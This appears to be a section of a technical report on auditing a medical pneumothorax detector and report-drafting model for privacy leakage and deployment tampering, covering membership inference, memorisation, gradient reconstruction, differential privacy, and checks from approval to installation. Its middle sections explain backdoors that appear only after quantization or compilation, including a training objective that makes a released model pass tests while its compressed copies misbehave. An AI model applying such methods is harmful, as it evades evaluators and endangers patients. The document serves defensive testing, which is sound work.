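AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/√(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen "with" score is higher than a randomly chosen "without" score. A value of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. The AUC in the example is 0.98.

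Training the reference models takes a lot of computation, which *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls the main obstacle to routine audits. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes offline LiRA, a version that needs less computation because it does not learn the "with" curve. The attacker trains only models that have not seen the record and measures how unusual the target's score would be for one of them. A newer attack, RMIA, also compares the record with many other people's records and needs only one or two reference models.

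### Membership tests on medical data

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, ran one of the first audits of individual patients. They used seven clinical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and calculated the AUC for every record. The attacker in their study needed only the model's prediction for the patient's record.

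Across all records, the attack was often little better than guessing, but in every dataset a small group of patients had scores close to 1. An average over the whole training set can therefore make a model look safe when it exposes some patients almost completely.

Some patients stayed exposed even when the attacker had only part of the record, such as one of the twelve signals in an electrocardiogram. Larger models exposed more people. In a collection of skin photographs, the share of patients with an AUC of at least 0.95 was zero for the smallest model the team compared and about one in ten for a much larger one that diagnosed more accurately. The collection has no patient identifiers, so the team treated each photograph as a separate patient.

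Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models without training any models themselves. They used one existing model as the reference and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so part of this success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images. The team points out that a real attacker would also encounter such differences.

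How engineers train a model can affect leakage more than how well the model diagnoses. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used pretrained networks, which they kept fixed, to turn chest X-rays into lists of numbers, then trained small classifiers on those numbers. The table shows some of their results on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training-set members that the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members.

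| Pretrained network and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Patients with a membership AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, linear classifier | 0.733 | 0.5% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO, linear classifier | 0.772 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, small neural network, 5 passes through the data | 0.770 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, small neural network, 30 passes | 0.766 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

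The last 25 training passes made the RAD-DINO classifier leak far more without improving its diagnostic performance. An engineer could remove most of the leakage by stopping training earlier or choosing the linear classifier, although on a second dataset this lowered the BiomedCLIP classifiers' diagnostic AUC by up to about 0.02. The five-pass figures come from a single run, and RAD-DINO's developers had already used CheXpert to build it, so these results may not carry over to a detector whose engineers train the whole network.

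### How often a positive result is right

Even at a low FPR, most of an attack's positive calls can be wrong if few of the candidates are members. Suppose an attack on the detector has a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 0.1%, and the attacker has 100,000 candidates. If half are members, the attack correctly flags 1,000 people and wrongly flags 50, so about 95% of its positive calls are right. If only 1% are members, it correctly flags 20 people and wrongly flags 99, so about 17% are right.

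The second case is closer to an attacker who checks each person on a city's patient list. Someone who already suspects that a particular person took part in a study starts from much better odds, so the same positive result would leave them more certain that the person did.

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that earlier evaluations overstated the danger by assuming that half the candidates were members of the training set. Those evaluations also often used overfitted models and set the attack's threshold using the target's own training data, which an outsider would not have. When the researchers removed these advantages, precision often fell substantially. The records the attack identified as members at very low false-positive rates also changed greatly from one training run to the next. The researchers tested on small photographs, traffic signs and shopping records, so the size of the effect in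 medicine is uncertain.

Knolle and colleagues average over many models to find patients whom a training method tends to expose. A manufacturer needs this measurement to decide whom to protect. Jebreel and Sánchez ask whether an attacker can trust a single answer from one model, which helps the manufacturer judge how much harm a particular attacker could do.

The harm also depends on what membership in the training data reveals about a patient. For the detector, membership reveals that someone had a chest X-ray at one of five hospitals. Knolle and colleagues give the more serious example of a model that predicts the response to cancer immunotherapy, where membership reveals that the person has cancer.

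### Patients with rare features

A model can learn a common pattern from thousands of patients, but it may have to fit an unusual patient individually. Knolle and colleagues found that small groups were often over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the mammogram data, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in that 1% as in the whole dataset, even though the models predicted only breast density and were not given the cancer findings. In the emergency-department data, patients with Medicaid insurance appeared more than twice as often as expected, and Black patients 31% more often.

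Askari and Golnari also found that patients with rare findings, several findings or few similar patients in the data were easier to identify. They then tested whether information about age, sex and race in the model caused the exposure. Erasing most of the demographic information that a linear classifier could detect left the attack's success almost unchanged. It did make one classifier fairer. The difference in how often it classified sick people as healthy, between patients under 40 and the largest age group, fell from 0.167 to 0.054. A manufacturer that removes demographic information to improve fairness should therefore not assume that this also protects privacy.

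Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the score of their most exposed record, since identifying one record identifies the patient. This can mislead, because a patient with ten X-rays has ten chances of getting a high score by luck. Askari and Golnari found that much of the apparent effect of having many images disappeared when they instead used each patient's average score or the score of one random record. For the detector, testers should report both the highest and the average score.

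### Model inversion and average-looking patients

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues first demonstrated model inversion in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), using models that recommend a dose of warfarin from a patient's genes and background. They showed that an attacker with the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. The attacker tries each possible genotype and favors those that are common in the population and fit the known facts, including the dose.

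If a gene affects how much of a drug a patient needs, an accurate dosing model lets an attacker infer which variant of the gene any patient taking the drug has, including people whose data was not used in training. That may harm the patient, but removing the patient's record from training would hardly change the harm. To show that training leaked patient data, a tester must find that the attacker's inferences are more accurate for training patients than for comparable people outside the training set.

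Images raise the same problem. An attacker can start with a random image and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise a pneumothorax detector's score. The result might be a blurred chest with a dark rim around one lung, a feature many pneumothoraces share. This image shows what the detector has learned about the condition, but it doesn't prove that the attacker has recovered a particular patient's X-ray.

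To check whether the model reproduces details from its training images, testers can compare each reconstruction with images from 10,000 training patients and 10,000 similar patients whom the engineers left out of training. If the model has learned only general anatomy, the closest match should be a training patient about half the time. In 100 reconstructions, 52 matches to training patients would be unremarkable, while 80 would be strong evidence that the training data influenced the details. A radiologist should still inspect the closest pairs, because a reconstruction can be slightly closer to a training image without identifying anyone.

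### Memorisation in models of health records

A health-record foundation model learns from long sequences of diagnoses, drugs and test results, then predicts what comes next. An attacker who knows part of a patient's history could enter it and see whether the model supplies the rest. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested this attack on EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified hospital records. Their attacker could only enter prompts and read the outputs.

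When the team gave the model only a patient's age, it never predicted a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of attempts, the team's threshold. With the first 50 codes of each record, it crossed the threshold for mental-health conditions 202 times and was right in 72% of those cases. The team had removed the codes that directly stated the condition, but good medical inference could still explain many correct answers. In one case, the model predicted HIV after an immune-cell test that often suggests it. In another, which the team flagged for investigation, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from a history of falls and little other information.

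Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the age in suspicious prompts to test whether the model had memorised one person or learned a general pattern. They would treat a prediction that disappeared after a small change as a sign of memorisation. In the examples they show, predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests a general pattern. They also prompted the model with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data, and two raised concern. One was dependence on sedatives, which is itself a form of substance abuse, so predicting substance abuse from it is weak evidence of memorisation.

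Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They gave it the shortest opening that uniquely identified each of 300 training patients with depression, and did the same for 300 patients with depression whom the model had never seen. At its best stage of training, the model produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the unseen patients. It also produced one in 11% of continuations for training patients who had no such diagnosis, so an attacker could not reliably treat a mention of depression as a disclosure.

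The team then added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record and trained a second model. Medical knowledge cannot predict a random label, so any success better than chance must come from memorisation. The AUC for recovering the labels was 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for the rest. This is weak memorisation spread over many people, and few labels could be recovered with confidence.

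A test may find little leakage because it is a poor test, so Stibbe and colleagues also overtrained a model on 1,000 patients. The test recovered almost all of that model's labels, which shows that it can detect strong memorisation. A better attack might still find more leakage, particularly because the short prompts contained little clinical information.

### Clinical text and generated images

Language models can repeat training text word for word. Hospitals often adapt a general model by continuing its pretraining on medical text and then fine-tuning it for a task. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that up to 87% of the content memorised during continued pretraining remained after fine-tuning. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that its own fine-tuning will remove patient text from a supplier's model. Memorisation could also increase while the error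 on held-back data was still falling, so ending training when that error stops falling may be too late to prevent it.

Deleting exact duplicates gives only partial protection. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found that a slightly altered copy of a passage could contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Doctors often copy yesterday's note and change a few words, and a filter that removes only identical notes would keep every version.

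The choice of attack depends on the kind of model. *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* explains that prompting for training text does not work on a fine-tuned model that only labels words, such as a tool that finds names in clinical notes. Membership tests suit such a tool better.

Image generators can reproduce whole records. Knolle and colleagues note that researchers have extracted individual training images from diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. In 2025, Dar and colleagues reported that diffusion models had memorised patient scans. These models generate images without a prompt, so an attacker would only have to sample pictures. Askari and Golnari cite this work and a later study of fine-tuned medical models as evidence that rare and distinctive examples are at greater risk.

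If the detector's manufacturer used generated X-rays to enlarge its training set, it could test the generator with the nearest-match method described above. Among 1,000 generated images, about 500 should be closest to a training patient by chance. A count of 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that. Even if the count is close to 500, testers should inspect the closest matches, since three exact copies would hardly change it.

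### Reconstruction from federated updates

In federated learning, the weight changes that a hospital sends can contain information about its X-rays. A simple case shows why. Suppose each output zᵢ of a layer is the sum of the inputs xⱼ multiplied by weights Wᵢⱼ, plus a constant bᵢ. When the training program calculates how to reduce the error L, it finds:

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ)xⱼ and ∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ

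Dividing the first value by the second gives xⱼ exactly, unless the second is zero. If this is the network's first layer and the hospital has trained on one image, whoever receives the update can recover every pixel.

Real updates are harder to attack. When an update is based on several images, the division gives only a weighted mixture of them. Most image networks also have a different kind of first layer, so the attacker must start with a random image and adjust it until it would produce a similar update. A hospital that trains the detector for many steps on thousands of X-rays before sending anything reveals much less about each one. An attacker who runs the server can make this easier by requesting updates based on very few images or by changing the network's design.

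The server can use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the hospitals' updates, although this also hides any poisoned updates. It does not prevent the finished model from leaking patient data. Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning gives no protection against their membership attack, because the attacker queries the model after training ends.

### What differential privacy guarantees

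Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the result of training. A training method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The value δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit set by ε fails. Knolle and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of records.

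The usual way to do this is to calculate each record's effect on the weights separately, reduce any effect above a fixed limit to that limit, and add random noise to the total. An unusual X-ray then cannot change the weights by more than the limit, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership attacks. Let S be all the models for which the attacker would say "member". If D contains the patient's record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the TPR and the probability on the right is the FPR, so:

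TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows the limit at an FPR of 0.1% when δ is negligible.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | Almost 100% |

For ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because the TPR can't exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models that the attacker calls "non-member" gives a related bound that caps the TPR at about 99.97%.

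Testers can also use the formula to check a manufacturer's claim about ε. If an attack reaches a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1%, then e^ε must be at least 20 and ε at least 3.0. Unless sampling error explains it, that result would contradict a claim that the detector's training satisfied ε = 2. A failed attack does not confirm the claim, because a better one might succeed.

The guarantee usually covers one record, while a patient may have several. For a patient with five X-rays, record-level protection at ε = 1 guarantees only ε = 5 for the patient, and the highest possible TPR rises from 0.27% to about 15%. Knolle and colleagues observed this problem at ε = 1, where the attack on some patients exceeded the record-level limit. They recommend calculating the guarantee for all of each patient's records together.

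### The cost, and the dispute over ε

The noise that differential privacy adds to protect patients can also obscure clinical information. Fredrikson and colleagues tested differential privacy on their warfarin models using simulated clinical trials. The settings strong enough to stop their inversion attack would have exposed patients to a higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death. They used methods available in 2014, and Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which strong privacy guarantees reduced accuracy very little. Jebreel and Sánchez, however, write that differential privacy inevitably makes models less useful. They prefer ordinary measures against overfitting, which do less harm to the model but don't guarantee privacy.

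*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that members of smaller groups were easier to identify, and that differential privacy reduced this risk but could severely reduce a model's usefulness for those groups. A group with few examples has less total influence on the weights, so the same amount of noise obscures more of what the model could learn about it. The detector's data contain few small pneumothoraces, so the manufacturer should repeat its separate test on them for every privacy setting it considers.

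Experts disagree about how small ε needs to be. Jebreel and Sánchez treat values up to 1 as meaningful, but machine-learning researchers often report results at ε = 8, where models are usually more accurate. Their best argument is that the formula describes a worst case, in which the attacker may know every other record and see every step of training, and that real attacks are generally much less successful. Knolle and colleagues show that average results hide highly exposed patients, which weakens this argument, and they conclude that stopping membership attacks takes stronger protection than researchers had thought.

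For the detector, ε = 8 would not be a convincing safeguard on its own. The manufacturer could still use that value if patient-level attacks found little exposure, but it should then cite the attack results as its evidence rather than the privacy guarantee.

### A test procedure for the detector

To check whether patient data leaks into the development systems, testers create 20 fictional patients, each with an invented surname that appears nowhere else. *A Practical Framework for Evaluating Medical AI Security* (Wang, Zhang and Yagemann, 2025) proposes giving synthetic patients a name, date of birth, medical record number and social security number, and counting how many of these leak. Testers send the fictional patients through an isolated copy of the pipeline, with the names of ten also visible in the X-ray image. They make some files fail on purpose so that the programs write error messages.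 They then search every notebook, log, cache and backup, using character recognition for the images. No identifier should appear after the step that removes them. Testers should also hide one file for the search to find, because a search that misses it may have missed others. They then repeat the search on the real systems, looking for the hospitals' record-number formats.

To check whether the language model that drafts reports memorises patient records, testers write 200 fictional notes and add 100 of them, chosen at random, to the training data of an isolated copy trained for the audit. They keep the other 100 out. Suppose the copy then correctly completes the record numbers of nine planted patients and none of the others. Without memorisation, the chance that all nine would be planted patients is about one in 600. Testers can also measure how highly the copy ranks the correct seven-digit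 number among all ten million possibilities. A number it has not memorised has a one in 10,000 chance of ranking in the top 1,000. Some planted notes should appear several times with small changes, because real notes do.

**Testers should run the membership test at a low FPR.** Engineers train 200 reduced versions of the detector, each on a random half of the patients. Knolle and colleagues made this practical by shrinking most images to 64 by 64 pixels, and estimated that repeating all their experiments would take about 900 hours on one A100 processor. Small images may lack details that the full detector could memorise, so testers should also attack the released model. They need non-members from the same five hospitals as the members. The 2,000 test studies come from other hospitals, so an attack could appear to work by recognising the hospital. There are also too few test studies. At an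 FPR of 0.1%, 2,000 non-members would produce about two false positives, too few to measure the rate, while 20,000 would produce about 20.

To test for extraction, testers prompt the drafting model with the openings of real training notes and of similar notes from outside the training data, then compare how often it reproduces the rest. They should include sentences with rare phrases, since those are the most likely to identify someone. If the hospitals train together, testers also try to rebuild images from a simulated hospital's update, first when it is computed from one image and then when it is computed from the number used in practice. The attack succeeds if they can use a rebuilt image to pick out its original from 1,000 X-rays from the same hospital.

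The report should show the TPR, the FPR and the number of highly exposed patients for each hospital, age group, sex, race and rare finding. The TPR could be 0.5% overall but 6% for patients with small pneumothoraces. Some groups will be too small to estimate an FPR of 0.1% reliably, so testers should also give the counts and use the record-level AUCs from the 200 models. To see what scores arise by chance, they should shuffle the membership lists and repeat the calculation. In Askari and Golnari's study, 1% of patients still scored above about 0.61 after shuffling, so for the detector, a patient whose highest score was 0.6 would not be a cause for concern.

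These reports and the list of exposed patients are sensitive too, and the manufacturer should protect them like the training data.

### When privacy law may treat a model as personal data

In the United States, HIPAA mainly covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It protects health information that identifies a person or that someone could reasonably use to identify one. HIPAA would generally not apply to a model trained on properly de-identified records, but it could apply to model weights held by one of these organisations if someone can extract a named patient's record from the weights. California's consumer privacy law explicitly covers personal information in AI systems that can output it, but exempts much of the medical information that HIPAA already covers.

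In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people and gives health data extra protection. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The Board said regulators should judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The detector's manufacturer could offer its membership and extraction tests as evidence of anonymity, but a single patient's record recovered from the model would count heavily against that claim.

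## Testing the path from approved model to clinical use

The manufacturer approves one set of model files, but a hospital rarely runs exactly those files. Engineers convert them to another format, compress them and package them with other software. Hospital staff then install the product and adjust its settings. Any of these steps can change what the pneumothorax detector does without changing the approved copy in the registry.

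| Step | What could change | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | The converter replaces an operation with one that behaves differently | Scores change for some X-rays |
| Compression | Weights lose precision | Scores shift slightly, or a hidden behaviour appears |
| Packaging | The package contains a different version of the image library | The software resizes X-rays differently and blurs thin edges |
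| Configuration | Someone raises the threshold or swaps the two output labels | The detector misses more cases, or flags healthy lungs and ignores collapsed ones |
| Distribution | The update server offers an old package | A hospital installs a model with a known fault |
| Installation | The hospital's processor or runtime library differs from the tested one | Scores close to the threshold may cross it |
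| Site adjustment | A setting for a new scanner inverts the brightness | The model receives negative images |

Some of these faults would be obvious. If its labels were swapped, the detector would flag only 40 of 400 positive studies and 1,520 of 1,600 negative ones, and radiologists would complain on the first day. A change in resizing would be harder to notice, because it might make the detector miss only a few small pneumothoraces a month.

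### Faults in format conversion

Engineers often build a model in one program, such as PyTorch, and run it in another that is faster or better suited to the hospital's hardware. Many use the ONNX format to move models between programs. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, analysed 200 closed problem reports about two ONNX converters. A third of the reports concerned converted models that behaved incorrectly. Because the analysis covered only reported problems, it does not show how often conversion goes wrong. An earlier study they cite found failures in 10 of 36 conversions between frameworks.

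A wrong score from a converted model is harder to notice than a crash during conversion, because it looks like any other score. Yet in a survey by Jajal and colleagues, only five of the 16 engineers who explained how they deal with ONNX problems mentioned running the model to test it.

### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Quantization makes a model smaller and faster by storing its weights less precisely. In a simple 8-bit scheme, each weight becomes a whole number from −127 to 127, multiplied by a shared scale. If the scale is 0.01, weights of 0.416 and 0.424 both become 0.42. Many full-precision models therefore turn into the same quantized model, so an attacker can publish a harmless model that becomes harmful when it is quantized.

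*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this with a language model that writes code. At full precision, 82.6% of its code was secure, but after 8-bit quantization less than 3% was. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a more complex family of compression methods. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) extended it to pruning, which removes some of the model's weights.

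Each of these attacks targeted one kind of compression. In October 2026, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, described a single attack on 13 methods of quantization, pruning and model merging, which combines the weights of two models. The attacker trains the model to minimise:

L_harmless(θ) + Σ λ_T L_harmful(T(θ))

Here θ is the released weights, T(θ) is the weights after a change T, and λ_T sets how much that change counts. Each L measures how far the model's answers are from the harmless or harmful ones the attacker wants. The first term trains the released model to pass its tests, and the second trains every altered copy to misbehave.

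Across four language models and three kinds of misbehaviour, 137 of 156 combinations misbehaved in at least 20% of tests. That threshold is fairly low, but some results were much stronger. One model inserted a chosen brand name in 1% of its answers before compression and in 97% after compression with a common 4-bit method. The attack also worked with five of six methods it had not targeted.

The success rate depended on the exact quantization settings. Some quantization methods use sample data to choose the rounded weights, and with one of these methods the success rate was 16% for one sample and at least 82% for three others. A manufacturer that tests one compressed version therefore learns little about versions made with other settings.

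These experiments used language models. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a similar attack on small image classifiers, which are more like the detector. The backdoor became effective only when the researchers reduced the weights from 32 bits to 8, and it then succeeded more than 90% of the time. None of these studies tested a medical model.

Compression can also hide an ordinary backdoor from scanning tools. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tried five detection methods on image classifiers with a standard backdoor. The overall detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to zero at 8 bits, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Although the methods were already poor before compression, both versions should be scanned, because compression can activate a backdoor that a scan of the original would miss and can make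 other backdoors harder to find.

### Backdoors activated by a compiler

A compiler turns a model into a program for a particular processor and often rearranges the model's calculations to speed them up. Computers round numbers as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured these differences in ordinary image classifiers. The differences were tiny, and none changed a decision in the samples of 100 images that the team checked.

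Chen and colleagues then built models in which an early layer greatly amplifies such a difference, but only when the image contains a trigger. They tested six models with three unmodified compilers on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, it worked on 96.6% to 100% of images.

After compilation, the tampered models agreed with the originals on 99.91% to 100% of ordinary images. Untampered models agreed on 99.94% to 100%, so the agreement rate could not be used to detect tampering reliably. One version of the attack succeeded 99.79% of the time with a particular compiler and graphics processor, but at chance level in five other set-ups. A manufacturer that tests the detector only on its own computers could therefore miss an attack aimed at one hospital's hardware.

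In three of the compiler experiments, fine-tuning reduced the success rate from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, still above chance. Zhan and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that harmless fine-tuning could activate their attack. A hospital that retrains the detector on local X-rays might accidentally activate an attack in the same way.

Zhan and colleagues urge developers to evaluate models in the form that users will run. For the detector, this means repeating the full evaluation with the converted, compressed and compiled model on every supported type of processor. The registry approval should then list the hashes of those final files.

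### Comparing the reference and installed models

To check an installation, testers send the same X-rays to the installed detector and to a reference copy of the approved model. The installed detector should receive them by the normal route through the hospital's imaging archive, because sending them straight to the model would bypass several steps that might have changed.

Testers compare four things: the prepared image that enters the model, the score, the flag and the message that the radiologist sees. If the prepared images differ, the fault is in the preprocessing. If the scores match but the flags do not, someone has probably changed the threshold or the labels.

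The comparison uses only two outputs for each X-ray, so the X-rays do not need diagnoses. The manufacturer should therefore use a separate set of 2,000 X-rays and keep its 2,000 test studies off hospital servers.

If all 2,000 flags agree, the true disagreement rate could still be slightly above zero. The 95% upper limit is the rate p at which a run of 2,000 agreements would happen only 5% of the time:

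(1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a limit, p, of about 0.15%. The limit applies to X-rays like those in the sample, drawn at random from the hospital's ordinary work. It is much weaker for rare cases. If the sample contains 80 small pneumothoraces, the limit for that group is about 3.7%.

This assurance doesn't extend to inputs that an attacker chooses. A detector with the corner-mark backdoor could agree with the reference on every ordinary X-ray. Testers can easily run both copies on thousands of X-rays with added marks, because nobody has to label the images, but they still have to guess the trigger.

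Running 2,000 cases at every hospital after every update may be impractical. The manufacturer could instead run them on its own copy of each supported set-up, then run 50 at each hospital after installation. If all 50 agree, the disagreement rate could still be as high as about 5.8%, but a well-chosen set would quickly reveal swapped labels or inverted images. The set should include every scanner type at the hospital and several scores close to the threshold.

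IMDRF also suggests releasing a device in phases across sites. If the detector behaves differently at the first hospital, the manufacturer can stop the release before the others install it.

### Setting tolerances

A compressed model will rarely reproduce the original scores exactly, so testers need to decide beforehand how much difference is acceptable. They can start by converting and compressing an older version of the detector that they trust, running it on every supported processor and recording how far the scores move. If the largest difference is 0.012, the manufacturer might set these limits for the new version:

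- The prepared images match exactly, since compressing the model should not affect them.
- No score differs from the reference by more than 0.02.
- The average difference, counting rises as positive and falls as negative, is between −0.001 and 0.001.
- An engineer investigates every changed flag, and no more than four of the 2,000 flags change.

The limit on the average catches a small shift in one direction. If every score fell by 0.015, each would pass the individual limit, but the detector would miss every pneumothorax that used to score between 0.5 and 0.515.

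The 0.02 limit also needs a clinical check. If many small pneumothoraces score just above 0.5, even a 0.02 difference could lower sensitivity for them, and the manufacturer should choose a more precise form of compression. It should not widen a tolerance after a failed test unless it can explain the failure and repeat the test on new cases.

Generated text needs a different comparison because a language model can word the same finding in many ways. For the model that drafts X-ray reports, testers can compare the findings, such as which lung has collapsed. They should first run the approved version twice on the same X-rays to see how often its findings change between runs.

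### Tampering, interrupted updates and rollback

The hospital server should check the package's signature before installation and again whenever the detector starts. A signature check at the manufacturer's update server does not detect later changes to the files.

Site settings are harder to protect because they differ between hospitals. The manufacturer can sign a list of the settings it has validated, and the detector can reject any others. If the list allows thresholds of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, an administrator cannot enter 0.7. A change from 0.5 to 0.55 would still lower sensitivity, so it needs approval from an authorised clinician and an entry in the log.

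IMDRF's draft advises manufacturers to verify the installation and plan for version control and rollback, but its deployment section gives no tests for tampering. The tests below use a copy of the hospital server that plays no part in patient care.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Changes one byte of the installed weights and restarts the detector | The detector does not load the model, and staff receive an alert |
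| Changed threshold | Tries to set 0.7 through the settings page, the settings file and the database, using every type of hospital account | The detector never runs with a threshold of 0.7, and the log shows each attempt |
| Swapped labels | Reverses the output labels in the settings file | The signature check fails |
| Replaced library | Installs another version of the image library | The detector does not start |
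| Interrupted update | Cuts the power or network during download, file replacement and restart | The server runs either the complete old version or the complete new one |
| Rollback | Runs the genuine, signed installer for the withdrawn version 9 | The server refuses to install it |
| Blocked updates | Blocks the update server until after the next release is due | Staff receive an alert that the detector may be out of date |
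| Recovery | Erases the server and restores it from a backup | The approved version and settings return within the agreed time |

During each failure, the tester should also send a positive X-ray and check what the radiologist would see. The screen must show that the detector has not analysed the study. If there is just no flag, a radiologist could take that as a negative result.

An update is most vulnerable while the installer is replacing files, because an interruption could leave new weights beside old settings. A safer installer puts the new version in a separate folder, checks it there and switches over in one step. Testers should interrupt the update at many points, because an installer that recovers from one interruption may fail to recover from another.

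The server can block version 9 by storing the lowest version number it is allowed to install. The manufacturer raises that number when it withdraws a version for safety or security reasons, and hospitals can still return to earlier versions that the limit allows. An attacker might try to get around the limit by restoring an old backup of the whole server, including the old limit, so the tester should try this too. After any restoration, the server should get the current limit from the manufacturer before it analyses patients' X-rays.

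A recovery rehearsal should involve the hospital staff who would do the work and end with the 50-case comparison. The manufacturer should also rehearse the theft of its signing key. Hospitals would then have to stop trusting the old key and install a new one by a route the thief cannot use.

### Releasing a retrained model under a PCCP

Each retrained version of the detector should pass these security checks in order, and the manufacturer should write them into its PCCP:

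1. **Data.** Every batch has a provenance record and has passed the screening for poisoned records.
2. **Training.** The signed provenance record names the approved data, code and starting weights.
3. **Evaluation.** The model meets the signed criteria, including those for small pneumothoraces.
4. **Privacy.** The membership and extraction tests stay within their limits.
5. **Final form.** The converted and compressed model passes the evaluation and the comparison on every supported processor.
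6. **First installation.** One hospital installs the model and passes the signature checks and the 50-case comparison before others receive it.

Someone outside the training team should have the authority to stop a release, and good sensitivity should not excuse a failed security check. The evaluators should compare each model with a fixed older version as well as with the previous quarter's. If sensitivity for small pneumothoraces falls by two percentage points each quarter, no single update looks alarming, but sensitivity drops from 75% to 67% in a year.

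A change can pass every test and still fall outside the plan. For example, a hospital might want to run the detector on a small computer beside the scanner, which would require 8-bit compression. If the plan covers only retraining, the manufacturer cannot use it to release the compressed model. The manufacturer must instead assess the change under FDA's ordinary rules, which require a new 510(k) submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If no submission is necessary, the manufacturer should record why. The hospital keeps the existing model until the manufacturer has settled the question.

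IMDRF notes that a PCCP can also cover customisation and local retraining where a regulator allows it. A manufacturer that expects to retrain the detector at individual hospitals should include this in the plan from the start, with the same security checks.

### Products built on another company's model

If a manufacturer builds a product on a language model that runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change the product's behaviour without changing any file the manufacturer holds. IMDRF lists changes in third-party models as a cause of declining performance, and its advice on checking suppliers covers their update schedules and support commitments.

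The contract for the model that drafts X-ray reports should name a fixed version and require the supplier to give notice before any change. The supplier could still alter the model and keep the same version name, so the manufacturer also needs its own test. Every night, it could send the model the same 300 X-rays, all from patients who have agreed to this use, and count the drafts with a serious error.

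If the approved version makes about six such errors a night, an alarm set at 13 would seldom sound by chance. An update that raised the error rate from 2% to 8% would trigger it on more than 99% of nights, but one that raised the rate to 3% would trigger it on only about 12%, assuming the errors are independent. The manufacturer could detect smaller changes by comparing each draft with the approved version's draft for the same X-ray. If the alarm sounds, the product should stop showing drafts, and radiologists can write their own reports until the manufacturer finds the cause.

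Some products also use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to the model. Changing a document can then change the output even if the model stays the same. If someone deletes a sentence telling staff to phone a doctor about any pneumothorax in a ventilated patient, the drafts may stop including that advice. An outdated guideline can cause the same harm without an attacker.

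The manufacturer should approve and sign each version of the collection, including the search index, and repeat the evaluation when a document changes. In an isolated copy, testers can edit an approved document, add an unapproved one and restore an old index. The product should reject all three. Testers should also replace a guideline through the proper procedure and check that the drafts follow the new advice, because the index might still contain the old text.

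FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, published on 18 August 2026, sets no requirements (FDA, 2026). FDA says the paper does not communicate even proposed expectations about the evidence in future submissions. According to the National Law Review (2026), FDA discusses monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, and asks how its expectations should apply when the manufacturer does not control the underlying model.

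Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that the paper's 26 questions also cover master files for these underlying models. A master file lets a supplier give FDA confidential information that a device manufacturer can refer to in its own submission. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that filing one would not authorise the model for any device use, and that the device manufacturer would still have to show that its product is safe and effective. A file describing the model in August would also not cover a November update unless the supplier had to revise the file.

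## Combining upstream tests with conventional runtime testing

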